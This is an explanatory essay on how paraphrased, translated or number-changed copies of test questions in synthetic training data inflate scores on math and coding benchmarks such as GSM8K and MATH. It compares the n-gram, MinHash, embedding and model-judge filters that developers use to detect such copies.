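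In one GSM8K test question, Emil is 19. When he is 24, he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The task is to find the sum of the father's and brother's ages today. In five years the father will be 48 and the brother 12, so they are now 43 and 7, and the answer is 50.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found a near-twin of this question in GSM8K's own training split. Diane is 16, and at 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. In 14 years Alex will be 60 and Allison 15, so they are now 46 and 1, and the sum is 47. If a is the person's age now and b the later age, both questions have the same solution:

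(2b − (b − a)) + (b/2 − (b − a)) = 2a + b/2

A student that has learned this pattern from Diane's question can solve Emil's by putting in 19 and 24. The table shows six training questions, each a little less similar to Emil's than the one before.

| Kind of training question | Example | Answer | What carries over to Emil's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Emil's question, word for word | 50 | Everything |
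| Paraphrase | Emil, now 19, will at 24 be twice as old as his brother and half as old as his father. How old are those two together today? | 50 | Steps and answer |
| Translation | The same question in German | 50 | Steps and answer |
| Same problem, new numbers | Diane's question | 47 | Steps |
| Same steps, new story | Three tanks each gain a litre an hour. One holds 19 litres. When it holds 24, it will hold half as much as the second and twice as much as the third. How much do those two hold now? | 50 | Steps, if the student sees the likeness |
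| Same style and topic | Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants a profit of $24. What should the selling price per share be? | 44 | General skill with word problems |

Lee's question comes from GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). Other people tried to pick out the GSM1k problem from a group of five and succeeded 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. So a question can look just like the test without copying anything from a particular test question. Few people would call training on questions like Lee's a leak.

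Researchers disagree about the middle of the table. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts a test question as directly leaked if it reached the training data in any form, including a paraphrase or a translation. The deciding question is whether keeping the test private would have prevented the exposure. It would not have done so for Diane's question, which would be in the training split even if nobody had published the test. The paper has a separate category, distributional contamination, for new test questions that follow a pattern the model has trained on heavily.

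In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026), a training question duplicates a test question if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, regardless of where the training question came from. By that definition, Diane's question is a duplicate of Emil's, and the question about the tanks probably is too.

The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same text. Suppose a teacher model rewrites Diane's question with new numbers and happens to pick 19 and 24. The result is Emil's question with different names, although the teacher never saw the test. Keeping the test private would not have prevented this, so nothing has leaked under the rule about origin. But the student has still practised a test question, so it counts as a leak under the rule about content. The rule about origin is more useful for judging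 whether a developer was careless, and the rule about content for judging how far to trust the score.

### Why a rewritten copy inflates the score

The case against training on rewritten copies of test questions has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A score shows general ability only if the test questions are new to the model.
2. A rewritten copy teaches the model the test question behind it.
3. So training on rewritten copies raises the score by more than it raises the model's ability.

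The first premise holds because a test is a sample. The 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test represent grade-school math problems in general, but only if the model has had no special preparation for those 1,319.

Seeing a test makes a model's score less trustworthy, but may not raise it if the model could have solved the questions anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both. This may be because their developers were more careful about leaks, but Zhang and colleagues lean towards the explanation that strong models reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they have seen GSM8K. They point out that Mistral Large was the only model in its family without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from leaks.

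Yang and colleagues tested the second premise directly. A strong model reworded each GSM8K test question, trying again whenever a check for matching text still linked the new version to the original. In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, which earns her $18. In the rewritten copy the ducks "produce" the eggs and breakfast becomes her "morning meal". The team then fine-tuned two Llama 2 models and gave them the original test:

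| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 28.7 |
| Paraphrased test questions | 86.7 | 95.3 |
| The test questions themselves | 100 | 100 |

The 7B model scored 13 points lower when trained on reworded questions than when it memorised the real ones, and the 13B model less than five points lower. A larger model seems to be better at recognising a question it has seen in other words. The blog post *Catch me if you can!* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) first announced the 13B model as a rival to GPT-4, adding that OpenAI's own method for finding contamination had found none, and then explained that the model had been trained on reworded test questions.

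MetaMath's 7B model is a better comparison than the untrained models, which almost any training on math problems would improve. It was built on the same Llama 2 model and scored 66.5%. Training on about 1,300 paraphrased test questions gave a score 20 points higher than training on MetaMath's 395,000 examples. Yang and colleagues did not give their GSM8K models a second math test, so they did not measure how much of the gain was real ability. But such a small set is very unlikely to have taught more arithmetic than MetaMath's.

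Training on translated test questions raises scores almost as much as training on paraphrased ones, at least for mathematics. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated the test questions from MathQA, a set of multiple-choice math word problems, into seven languages. They trained a separate copy of LLaMA3-8B on each translation, then tested it in English. Scores rose from 42.0% to between 81.7% (Korean) and 95.1% (French), compared with 97.8% after training on the English originals.

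The effect was weaker on tests with fewer numbers. On science questions from ARC-Challenge, the model scored lower after training on the Chinese or Korean translations than it had before. Yao and colleagues suspect that the translations, which LLaMA3-8B made itself, were poor, and that calculations with Arabic numerals are easier to memorise than verbal reasoning. The second explanation would make mathematics especially prone to this kind of leak, because a calculation such as 16 − 7 looks much the same in any language.

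### Rewrites of the training split

Rewriting the training split may also inflate the score even when no test question is involved, though this is harder to establish. Cobbe and colleagues had one group of writers produce all the GSM8K problems, then divided them into training and test questions. The two splits therefore share the writers' habits, including the length of the stories, the typical settings and the mix of operations. Hundreds of thousands of rewrites of the training questions will cover most of their close variations, and some will come close to test questions. A student model trained on them becomes well prepared for GSM8K in particular, so its score should rise more than its general ability.

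Cobbe and colleagues checked for reused templates, but Emil and Diane show that at least one near-copy got through.

The MuggleMath experiments fit the claim. Li and colleagues rewrote the GSM8K training problems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a LLaMA-2 model's internal representations, the rewritten questions fell in the same region as GSM8K, while most of MATH lay elsewhere. Training on a large set of rewrites raised a 13-billion-parameter student from 50.0% to 74.0% on GSM8K. When the student trained first on GSM8K data and then on MATH, it scored 9.4% on 500 MATH test questions, whether it had started with the original GSM8K problems or the large rewritten set.

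This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a gain can be real without reaching a much harder subject.

They also found that doubling the number of rewritten questions added about 7.4 points to LLaMA-7B's GSM8K score, compared with an earlier estimate of 6.5 points for doubling the number of human-written questions. Rewrites therefore helped about as much as new problems from the original writers. This could mean that rewrites are good practice material. It could also mean that both kinds of data prepare a model for the same test, and that the human-written training questions have always done this on a smaller scale.

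Li and colleagues also built two altered versions of the GSM8K test. Students trained with rewrites clearly beat students trained on the seeds alone on both versions, so the students trained with rewrites had not simply learned the test's wording. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about overfit models in general. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, did 6% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the new problems. When a score like this is inflated, inflation probably accounts for only part of it.

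### Practice, and what it has to achieve

Many people would object that practising similar problems is just learning. A pupil who works through forty exercises like those in the exam is studying, not cheating. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) notes more generally that any model that beats guessing must have got its ability from its training data, and not all of that data is contamination. On this view the harder claim is too broad, because it would condemn any training that resembles the test.

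Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a stronger version of the objection, that developers may not need models that cope with unfamiliar tasks if they can train them on every common task in advance. Such a model would be useful even if it could do little else.

The usual reply accepts that practice is legitimate and looks at its results. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination as a gain on one test that does not carry over, whatever caused it. They argue that the older definition, based on what the training data contains, has stopped being useful, since a large collection of internet text contains examples of almost any task. They separate three grades:

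- Syntax-specific: the gain disappears when someone rewords the test questions. The model has memorised the text.
- Sample-specific: the gain survives rewording but disappears on new questions of the same kind. The model has learned those particular problems.
- Benchmark-specific: the gain extends to new questions of the same kind but not to other tests of the same skill. The model has learned that style of test.

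Training on paraphrased test questions risks sample-specific contamination, while training on rewrites of the training split risks at most benchmark-specific contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues consider the benchmark-specific kind by far the least serious, since even small differences between two tests can change a model's scores for harmless reasons.

Their definition oddly lets a developer train on the entire test without the model counting as contaminated, as long as it does equally well on other tests. The result also depends on which other test the researcher picks. Almost any gain on GSM8K would look limited to that test if the researcher compared it with MATH, but almost none would if the comparison were a reworded GSM8K.

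The objection is a good defence of the training, because a narrow gain is worth having for someone whose problems resemble GSM8K's, but it doesn't justify treating a GSM8K score as a measure of mathematical reasoning in general. Spiesberger and colleagues give a similar answer to the bolder version of the objection. They argue that developers who mean to cover every task in advance should say openly that the training and test data are no longer separate, and that a model that does well on known tasks may still not be able to handle new ones.

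### Training on half a test

To check whether a gain is narrow, researchers can split a test in two and train a model on altered copies of the questions in one half. If the model improves only on that half, it has learned those questions. If it improves on both halves but not on other tests, it has learned that kind of test. If it also improves on other tests, it has learned something more general.

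Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this with mathematics in *DICE*. They had GPT-4 paraphrase half of the GSM8K test, then mixed the paraphrases into a general set of instructions and answers to make 25,000 training examples. They added the paraphrases either once (about 2% of the data) or five times (about 10%). The table gives results for LLaMA-2-7B, with the average of five other math tests in the last column.

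| Added to the training data | Copied half of GSM8K | Other half | Other math tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 | 5.6 | 27.2 |
| Exact copies, 10% | 94.1 | 15.7 | 26.1 |
| Paraphrases, 2% | 16.4 | 14.3 | 28.0 |
| Paraphrases, 10% | 29.7 | 30.4 | 24.7 |

Training on five exact copies of each question made the student memorise them, and it improved far less on the other half. Training on the paraphrases raised its scores on both halves by 25 points, while its average on the other tests fell slightly. Dekoninck and colleagues call this kind of gain benchmark-specific.

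The pattern was less clear for Phi-2, the second model in the study. With 2% paraphrases, it gained 7.6 points on GSM8K-type tests and 5.7 points on the other tests, so most of the gain carried over. The student models also started with very low scores because they had trained only on general instructions, so some of the improvement may just come from getting used to word problems that end in a number.

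The paraphrases also raised accuracy on the copied half to only about 30%, far below the 86.7% that Yang and colleagues reported for the same base model. The most likely reason is that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on the paraphrases alone, whereas here the paraphrases were a small part of a larger training set, so the student had less chance to memorise them.

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data is public. None of their three tests covers mathematics. MuSR tests reasoning about stories, ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and MBPP contains short programming tasks. The team trained the model on copies of half of each test, with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5. They also gave it a related test as a control: detective stories for MuSR, science questions for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval, another set of programming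 tasks, for MBPP. They made several kinds of altered copies for MuSR and ZebraLogic, and the table shows the most altered kind for MuSR and simple paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

| Test | Copies in training | Copied half | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Altered | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
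| | Exact | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Altered | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Altered | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The MuSR results show the pattern that Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization. Training on altered copies raised scores on both halves by more than 20 points, while scores on the detective stories hardly changed. Training on similar material that duplicated none of MuSR's questions barely changed the score. But the detective stories are a poor control. Olmo 3 scored 28% on them, when guessing would give about 24%, and a test this hard for the model may not show an improvement in its reasoning.

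On ZebraLogic, altered copies had almost no effect. When the team combined shuffling, substitution and paraphrasing, the score fell to about 28% on both halves. The team tentatively attributes this to the worked solutions, which drifted too far from the original puzzles along with the questions. The comparison between the halves is unreliable because Olmo 3's earlier training data already contained about half of ZebraLogic word for word.

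The MBPP results favour the objection. Altered copies raised scores on the related test by almost 12 points, more than on either half of MBPP, while exact copies mostly helped with the copied questions. Practice with varied versions of programming tasks apparently taught Olmo 3 something about programming. Each half has only 210 questions, and the standard errors are three to four points, so the seven-point gain on the uncopied half could be chance.

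These experiments used large doses of copies, but the team also tried a smaller dose on MuSR, based on their estimate of how common altered copies are in Olmo 3's training data. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with altered copies, four for each of the 125 questions in the copied half. After ten passes through the data, three models (Olmo 3, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B) scored 10 to 11 points higher on the uncopied half than the same models trained on clean data. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

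### Gains from getting used to the task

A model can also score higher by learning what a test requires, without seeing copies of its questions. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, measured this effect on mathematics. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points in published results.

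Wang and Heckel then gave every model, including the base model, the same short preparation. They first used reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer, then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding the model for agreeing with its own majority vote. After this, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. Results were similar on MATH-500, AIME and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. A model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger teacher, kept a consistent lead, so some training does add more than familiarity.

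The preparation may have taught the base model some mathematics as well as the format, in which case part of the original gap was real. It also used the test questions, which looks like the problem it was meant to control for. To check this, Wang and Heckel prepared models on half of MATH-500 and found that they scored almost the same on both halves. They did not single out models trained on rewritten questions. These models often get more practice with a test's format than any others, because their seed questions come from the same dataset as the test. A fair estimate of what rewriting adds would therefore need to give the comparison model the same preparation.

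## How test questions get into rewritten data, and which filters catch them

A developer can contaminate a training set without looking at the test, because test questions circulate on the web, in textbooks and in other people's datasets, and a teacher model may have memorized some of them. Developers therefore filter their training data by comparing it with the tests they plan to use. The most common kind of filter catches exact copies but usually misses rewritten ones.

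### How test questions get in

Sometimes the pool of seed problems already contains test questions. Contest organisers publish their problems, and people copy them into books, forums and datasets. *MathPile* (2023), which describes a large collection of math text, reports that exact lines from the MATH test were found at least 195 times in OpenWebMath, a public collection of math web pages, and 23 times in the MathPile collection itself, whose textbooks included books of contest problems that MATH also uses.

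Exact searches can miss reworded test questions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the OpenAI paper behind MATH-500, describes removing MATH problems from a training collection by matching text. It says the team could not guarantee that none remained, because people post reworded problems online and these are hard to detect.

The problem grows when developers pool many datasets. *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gathered 2.87 million questions from the training splits of open collections. Its filter still matched questions in the pool to 76.6% of MATH-500 and to 90% of each of the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC, an easier American contest. Some of those matches look like false alarms, but probably not most.

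A teacher model can also reproduce test questions from memory. The *TinyGSM* (2023) team had GPT models write 11 million grade-school problems without using the GSM8K test, but worried that GPT-3.5-Turbo had seen the test in its own training and might repeat parts of it. They found 22 questions that shared a run of 13 words with a test question. Yang and colleagues found a clearer case in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, which has altered copies of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval. One asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. The model could have written such a common exercise without remembering the test, but either way the student model practices on a version of a test question.

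Near-copies may also appear in the official training split. Yang and colleagues found them for 79 of the MATH test questions, or 1.6%. One test question is "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and a training question is "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The answer to both is 81. *Learn Beyond The Answer* (2024) used a cruder check and found that 228 test questions shared a run of 20 words with the training split. This check may find more because it also counts questions that share a long stock phrase or differ only in their numbers.

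This route makes the usual rule about training splits harder to apply. In *Noob question*, a user named HankN asked whether training on GSM8K's training split counts as contamination. The team behind Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard said no, as long as the training and test splits don't share nearly identical questions, and gave MATH as an example of a dataset whose splits do.

Finally, researchers publish rewritten test questions for legitimate reasons, and someone may later train on them. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), a study of contamination, rewords the GSM8K test questions but keeps every number and answer. MetaMath's backward test also consists of rewritten GSM8K test questions. A developer who merges public datasets could easily include such questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists synthetic data built from test problems among the sources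 of contamination in large collections, along with web pages that quote the tests and public datasets that include test splits.

### How rewriting multiplies a leak

One leaked seed can become dozens of training examples. MetaMathQA has 155,000 examples made from the 7,500 MATH training problems, an average of 20.7 each. If each of the 79 near-copied test questions matches a different seed, and the team used the seeds evenly, the number of examples that descend from near-copies is

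79 × 155,000 ÷ 7,500 ≈ 1,630

About 790 of these would pair the unchanged seed with a new solution, 530 would be paraphrases and 320 would be backward questions. The student makes three passes through the data, so it would train on each of the 79 questions about 62 times in one form or another. With the count of 228 instead of 79, there would be about 4,700 examples.

Both assumptions are rough. Two test questions may match the same seed, which would lower the total. The seeds were also used unevenly, since MetaMathQA has far fewer solutions to hard questions than to easy ones. An easy seed such as the one about multiples of 11 probably has more than 21 descendants.

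Rewriting leaves the share of leaked material at about 1%, both in the MATH seeds and in the examples made from them, but the student trains on each leaked question more often and in more forms. The test has 5,000 questions, so the 79 near-copies can add at most 1.6 points to the score. A model trained on the MATH seeds alone has some of that advantage too.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA searched the data from the later stages of training for two of its models, looking for copies and altered copies of questions from 30 tests. The team removed 20,671 examples, which matched 1,808 test questions, or about 11 per question.

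No one seems to have published an independent check of MetaMathQA against both the GSM8K and MATH tests. The question came up on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, after Yeyito, in *Tool*, posted a program that looks for signs of contamination in models. A member of the MetaMath team replied that all the data came from the two training splits and pointed to the published sources. Another user asked whether the team had accounted for the near-copies within MATH but got no answer in the thread. When mrfakename, in *MetaMath QA*, raised reports of contamination with the developers of OpenChat, another model, they passed on the MetaMath author's assurance that the dataset contains no test data. The assurance is probably true but doesn't cover near-copies of test questions that were in the training split from the start.

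### How common altered copies are

Yang and colleagues searched several public datasets for altered copies of test questions. MathInstruct is a collection of math problems that draws on MATH. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The two Evol-Instruct sets contain instructions that a model rewrote to make them harder.

| Training set | Size | Test | Test questions with an altered copy |
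|---|---|---|---|
| MathInstruct | 262,000 | MATH | 769 (15.4%) |
| MATH training split | 7,500 | MATH | 79 (1.6%) |
| CodeAlpaca | 20,000 | HumanEval | 21 (12.8%) |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | 78,300 | HumanEval | 13 (7.9%) |
| WizardLM-Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | MMLU | 75 (0.5%) |

MathInstruct contains by far the most test questions, with 769 from MATH. In the worst case, a student model that could solve none of them beforehand would gain 15 points on MATH from training on them, which is more than some rewriting methods add.

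In at least some of these searches, the team compared each test question only with the most similar training example, so the counts are probably too low. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, another version of the paper on Olmo 3, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for altered copies of a set of problems from the contest site CodeForces. They found copies of 28.4% of the problems when they checked only the closest match for each one, and 75.9% when they checked the 100 closest.

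That search covered 1% of the text used in Olmo 3's main training and all of its fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes in total. The team embedded each text and kept the closest 0.1% of matches with each test. They had a Gemini model judge samples of those matches, checked 190 of its judgments by hand, and ran a second pass with a stronger Gemini model. Every MBPP programming problem had at least one altered copy. Many of those problems are standard exercises, such as flattening a nested list, so many of the copies were probably written independently.

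This version of the paper also reports that 70% of ZebraLogic puzzles leaked word for word into Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, compared with about half in the other version. The team did not search for math tests, so the CodeForces and MBPP figures are weak evidence about leakage from GSM8K or MATH.

### Matching runs of words

An n-gram filter looks for runs of n words that appear in both the test questions and the training data. The K2-Horizon team, for example, indexes every run of eight tokens in the questions from 208 tests. A program then looks up each run of eight tokens from a training document and flags the document if it finds a match. The index makes this fast enough for collections of hundreds of billions of words. The team says the filter will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

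The pair about multiples of 11 shows why. The longest run of words the two questions share is "How many", so an n-gram filter would not match them at any sensible value of n. The test question is also only nine words long, so a filter that looks for 13-word runs and checks the question alone would miss even an exact copy.

Lowering n causes false alarms instead. In TinyGSM, 22 synthetic questions shared a run of 13 words with the GSM8K test, but about 38,000 shared a run of eight. The GSM8K question about Emil and its near-twin about Diane both contain "What is the sum of the ages of", which is eight words. That match is correct, but many unrelated age problems would match too. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) concludes that developers have no theoretically best way to balance the two kinds of error.

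Another approach is to measure how many words two texts share, in any order. If A and B are the sets of words in the two texts, the Jaccard similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The two questions about multiples of 11 have nine words each and five in common, so J = 5/13 ≈ 0.38. *Orca-Math* (2024) used this measure on its synthetic grade-school problems, with a threshold of 0.5, and found matches for eight test questions. Seven of these already had a match among the seed problems, so the synthetic problems added just one. But a threshold of 0.5 would have missed the pair about multiples of 11.

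Computing J for every pair of texts in a large collection takes too long, so developers estimate it with a method called MinHash. It turns each text into a short list of numbers and compares two texts only if parts of their lists agree. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaMath*, used it to remove repeated pages from a large collection of mathematical text. With their settings, two texts with similarity S become a candidate pair with probability

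P = 1 − (1 − S<sup>10</sup>)<sup>11</sup>

Two pages with similarity S become a candidate pair about 99% of the time for S = 0.9, 47% for S = 0.75 and 1% for S = 0.5. The method works well for near-identical pages, but with these settings a thorough paraphrase would rarely become a candidate.

### Comparing embeddings

An embedding filter compares meanings instead of words. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated:

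cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The developer removes training questions whose embedding similarity to any test question is above a set threshold. This catches many paraphrases, but Yang and colleagues found that no single threshold works for every subject. In their tests on MMLU, a threshold of 0.8 was about right for abstract algebra but missed rewritten sociology questions. A threshold of 0.4 raised many false alarms in algebra, because the embedding model rates even unrelated algebra questions as similar.

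Embeddings are unreliable at filtering out test questions for the same reason they are unreliable at measuring variety. In the TinyGSM team's trials, embeddings mostly reflected a question's topic and not its structure, so the team decided against an embedding filter.

### Asking a model to compare the questions

Yang and colleagues combined an embedding search with a model's judgment:

1. For each test question, an embedding model finds the k most similar training examples.
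2. A strong model, such as GPT-4, reads the test question with each of these examples and decides whether the example is a rewritten copy.
3. The system records every pair that the model marks as a copy.

They tested this judge against the simpler filters on 200 pairs of questions at a time, half of them true copies and half random pairs. Their measure was the F1 score. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really are copies, recall is the share of copies that the filter flags, and

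F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect filter scores 1, and one that catches no copies scores 0. The table gives scores for three MMLU subjects, in the order algebra, sociology and US history.

| Filter | Paraphrases | Chinese translations |
|---|---|---|
| Run of 10 words | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Embeddings, English model | 0.985 / 0.985 / 0.805 | 0.179 / 0.020 / 0 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.934 / 0.985 / 0.111 | 0.939 / 1 / 0.985 |
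| Model judge | 0.960 / 0.940 / 0.970 | 0.990 / 0.950 / 0.980 |

The judge is the only filter that scores above 0.9 in every column. It raised no false alarms, so its scores imply that it caught roughly 89% to 94% of the paraphrases. It also scored 0.974 to 0.995 on altered HumanEval problems. The embedding filters beat it in some subjects but failed badly in others, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which.

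The n-gram filter would score above zero on ordinary paraphrases, because careless ones often keep a run of ten words from the original. Yang and colleagues kept only rewritten questions that had passed a text-matching check, which are the hardest kind for such a filter to catch.

The n-gram filter also produced false positives. On exact copies it scored 0.926 in algebra and 0.816 in US history. If it caught all 100 copies in each subject, these scores imply that it also flagged 16 of the 100 random pairs in algebra and 45 in US history. Some of these errors occur because unrelated multiple-choice questions can have the same list of answers.

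The test is probably too easy because it uses random pairs, which rarely resemble each other. In practice, the judge receives only pairs that the embedding search has already found to be similar, and those are much easier to mistake for copies. None of the test pairs came from GSM8K or MATH.

### What developers do

The table compares the checks that six teams ran on their data.

| Data | Check | Tests covered | What it removed or found |
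|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMath | Run of 13 words in the problem and solution together | 12 | About 0.01% of documents |
| *K2-Horizon* | Run of 8 tokens | 208 | At most 0.026% of documents in any one kind of data |
| Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath* | Runs of 4 words, MinHash, then embeddings | 3 | Not reported |
| Toshniwal and colleagues | Embedding search, then a model judge | 4 | About 50,000 of 569,000 new questions |
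| He and colleagues | Embedding search, then a model judge | 14 | Matches for 76.6% of MATH-500 |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Two similarity measures, then a model judge | 30 | 0.09% of examples, matching 6.0% of test questions |

A tiny share of the training data can match a large share of a test, because a test has a few thousand questions and a training set has millions of examples. In the Nemotron data, less than a thousandth of the examples matched test questions, but the matches covered 6% of those questions. MegaMath's 0.01% would be about 20,000 of its 215 million documents, and its filter could not detect paraphrases.

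AgentMath, a system that solves contest problems by writing and running code, took its supervised training data from public collections. To remove overlaps with the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT contest, the team first compared four-word sequences and MinHash values, with a similarity threshold of 0.6. They then used an embedding model to remove the five most similar training problems. If that means five per test question, the embedding step works poorly on rewritten data. It removes five problems whether or not they are copies, and if the data held 21 reworded versions of a leaked question, 16 would remain unless the word checks caught them. For the reinforcement learning data, the team replaced this rule with a similarity threshold, which doesn't limit how many problems can be removed.

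Toshniwal and colleagues searched in the opposite direction from Yang and colleagues, finding the five most similar test questions from GSM8K, MATH, the 2023 AMC and the 2024 AIME for each synthetic question. A large Llama model then checked each pair twice, once in each order, because the order can affect a model's answer. If any of the ten answers was yes, they removed the synthetic question.

The direction of the search matters a great deal for rewritten data. A search that starts from each test question and looks at only the closest one or few training questions can show that the test question has leaked, but it will miss most of the copies if there are dozens. A search that starts from the training data checks every copy. DeepMath-103K and *MegaScience* (2025), a dataset of science questions, use the same method as Toshniwal and colleagues, although DeepMath-103K judges each pair only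 once.

Even a careful filter catches only questions from the tests it checks against. Omni-MATH, a set of about 4,400 olympiad problems, came out after Toshniwal and colleagues had finished training. They later found about 1.4% of its questions in their training data, although all their seed questions came from GSM8K and MATH. Anyone who reports a score on a new test needs to run the filter again for that test.

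He and colleagues also compared several open training sets for reinforcement learning, including Open-R1 and the DAPO dataset, with MATH-500. They flagged any pair of texts with more than 90% indel similarity, a measure based on how many characters must be inserted or deleted to turn one text into the other. Most of the datasets contained some matches, but DeepMath-103K had none. The measure catches only near-exact copies, so the other sets probably contain more altered copies than the comparison shows. The result for DeepMath-103K is also less informative than the others, because the team had already removed MATH-500 matches from it with a stricter filter.

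### False alarms and cost

The judge's verdicts are less clear-cut than its F1 scores suggest. He and colleagues give two examples of contamination that it found. In one, the AIME question asks how many paths across an 8-by-8 grid change direction exactly four times (294), while the flagged question asks for the total number of routes across a 20-by-20 grid (about 138 billion). In the other, the AMC question asks for the largest amount that coins of 6, 10 and 15 cents cannot make (29), and the flagged question asks the same about coins of 3, 5 and 9 cents (7). The questions in each pair share a topic, and the coin problems also share a method, but neither flagged question is a paraphrase. The 90% rate for AIME and AMC therefore includes some problems that are related but not copies.

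Toshniwal and colleagues' judge made finer distinctions but was not perfect either. One flagged question is a plain copy of a test puzzle about six people at a round table, two of whom must sit opposite each other. Only the names differ, and the answer is still 24. Another test question asks how many triplets (a, b, c) of rational numbers are the roots of x³ + ax² + bx + c = 0. The synthetic version says "real" instead of "rational". That looks like a paraphrase, but the answer rises from 3 to 4, because allowing irrational numbers adds one triplet. A student that memorised the synthetic answer would get the test question wrong, although the working would still help it.

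The team removed about 8.8% of the synthetic questions, which is a lot for a set built only from training problems. Near-copies in the MATH training split explain only part of this. If the 79 near-copies match 79 seeds that each produced an average number of rewrites, they account for about 6,000 of the 569,000 questions. The higher count of 228 gives about 17,000. The rest must be questions the teacher memorized, questions it reinvented, and false alarms.

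False alarms alone could produce a number this large. The rule removes a question if any of ten answers is yes. If the judge wrongly says yes with probability e each time, and the errors are independent, a sound question is lost with probability

1 − (1 − e)<sup>10</sup>

With e = 0.9%, this is about 8.6%, nearly all of what the team removed. The judge's errors are surely not independent, since the two orders of the same pair will often get the same verdict, so the true figure is smaller. Losing some sound questions matters little when a teacher can write more, but it matters more for scarce human-written problems. Wrong removals also make the share of removed questions a poor estimate of the amount of contamination.

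Judging also takes a lot of compute. Ten calls for each of 569,000 questions is 5.7 million calls to a 405-billion-parameter model, and comparing 2.87 million questions with five test questions each takes about 14 million calls to He and colleagues' smaller judge. Building all of DeepMath-103K cost $138,000 in GPT-4o fees and took 127,000 GPU hours, although much of that went on rating difficulty and generating solutions. Starting from the test set takes far fewer calls, since checking five neighbours for each of MATH's 5,000 test questions requires only 25,000.

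Embedding search takes a lot of computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight powerful GPUs to embed their 260 gigabytes, which included only 1% of the text for Olmo 3's main training. This is probably why teams that filter whole web collections rely on matching runs of words and keep model judges for the smaller datasets used later in training. The Nemotron team took this approach and found that using a strong judge is practical once similarity measures have cut the list of candidates. About 3% of the pairs that reached the judge were serious contamination.

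### Questions with changed numbers

The filters' results differ most for questions that have the same wording but different numbers, which rewriting produces in bulk. Indel similarity flags these as copies. In a question of 100 characters, changing $5.50 to $5.60 takes one deletion and one insertion, so the two versions are 99% similar. A good paraphrase gives away far more about the test question but may score well below the 90% threshold.

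A model judge's decisions depend on its instructions and how it interprets them. Toshniwal and colleagues' judge kept a question about the remainder when 5<sup>2005</sup> is divided by 27, although the MATH test includes one about the remainder when 5<sup>30</sup> is divided by 7. It also kept a question about arranging the letters of DETAIL, which resembles a test question about GAMMAS. GAMMAS has repeated letters, so the test question needs an extra step and its answer is 180, compared with 720 for DETAIL. The judge used by He and colleagues, which flagged the coin problems, would probably have removed both questions.

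Yang and colleagues leave open whether pairs like Emil's and Diane's questions count as contamination. They suspect that a model trained on them memorises the solution and generalises poorly beyond the pattern. But a filter that treated every such pair as contamination might remove much of the useful practice, because grade-school problems use a small number of patterns.

A developer who holds the training data can mark the test questions that also appear there with different numbers, then report the score with and without them. This avoids deleting training problems or first deciding whether such questions count as contaminated. If the two scores are close, the definition of contamination makes little difference. Excluding MATH's 79 near-copies would leave 4,921 questions, still enough for a reliable score.

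## Reading a model's score when its training data is hidden

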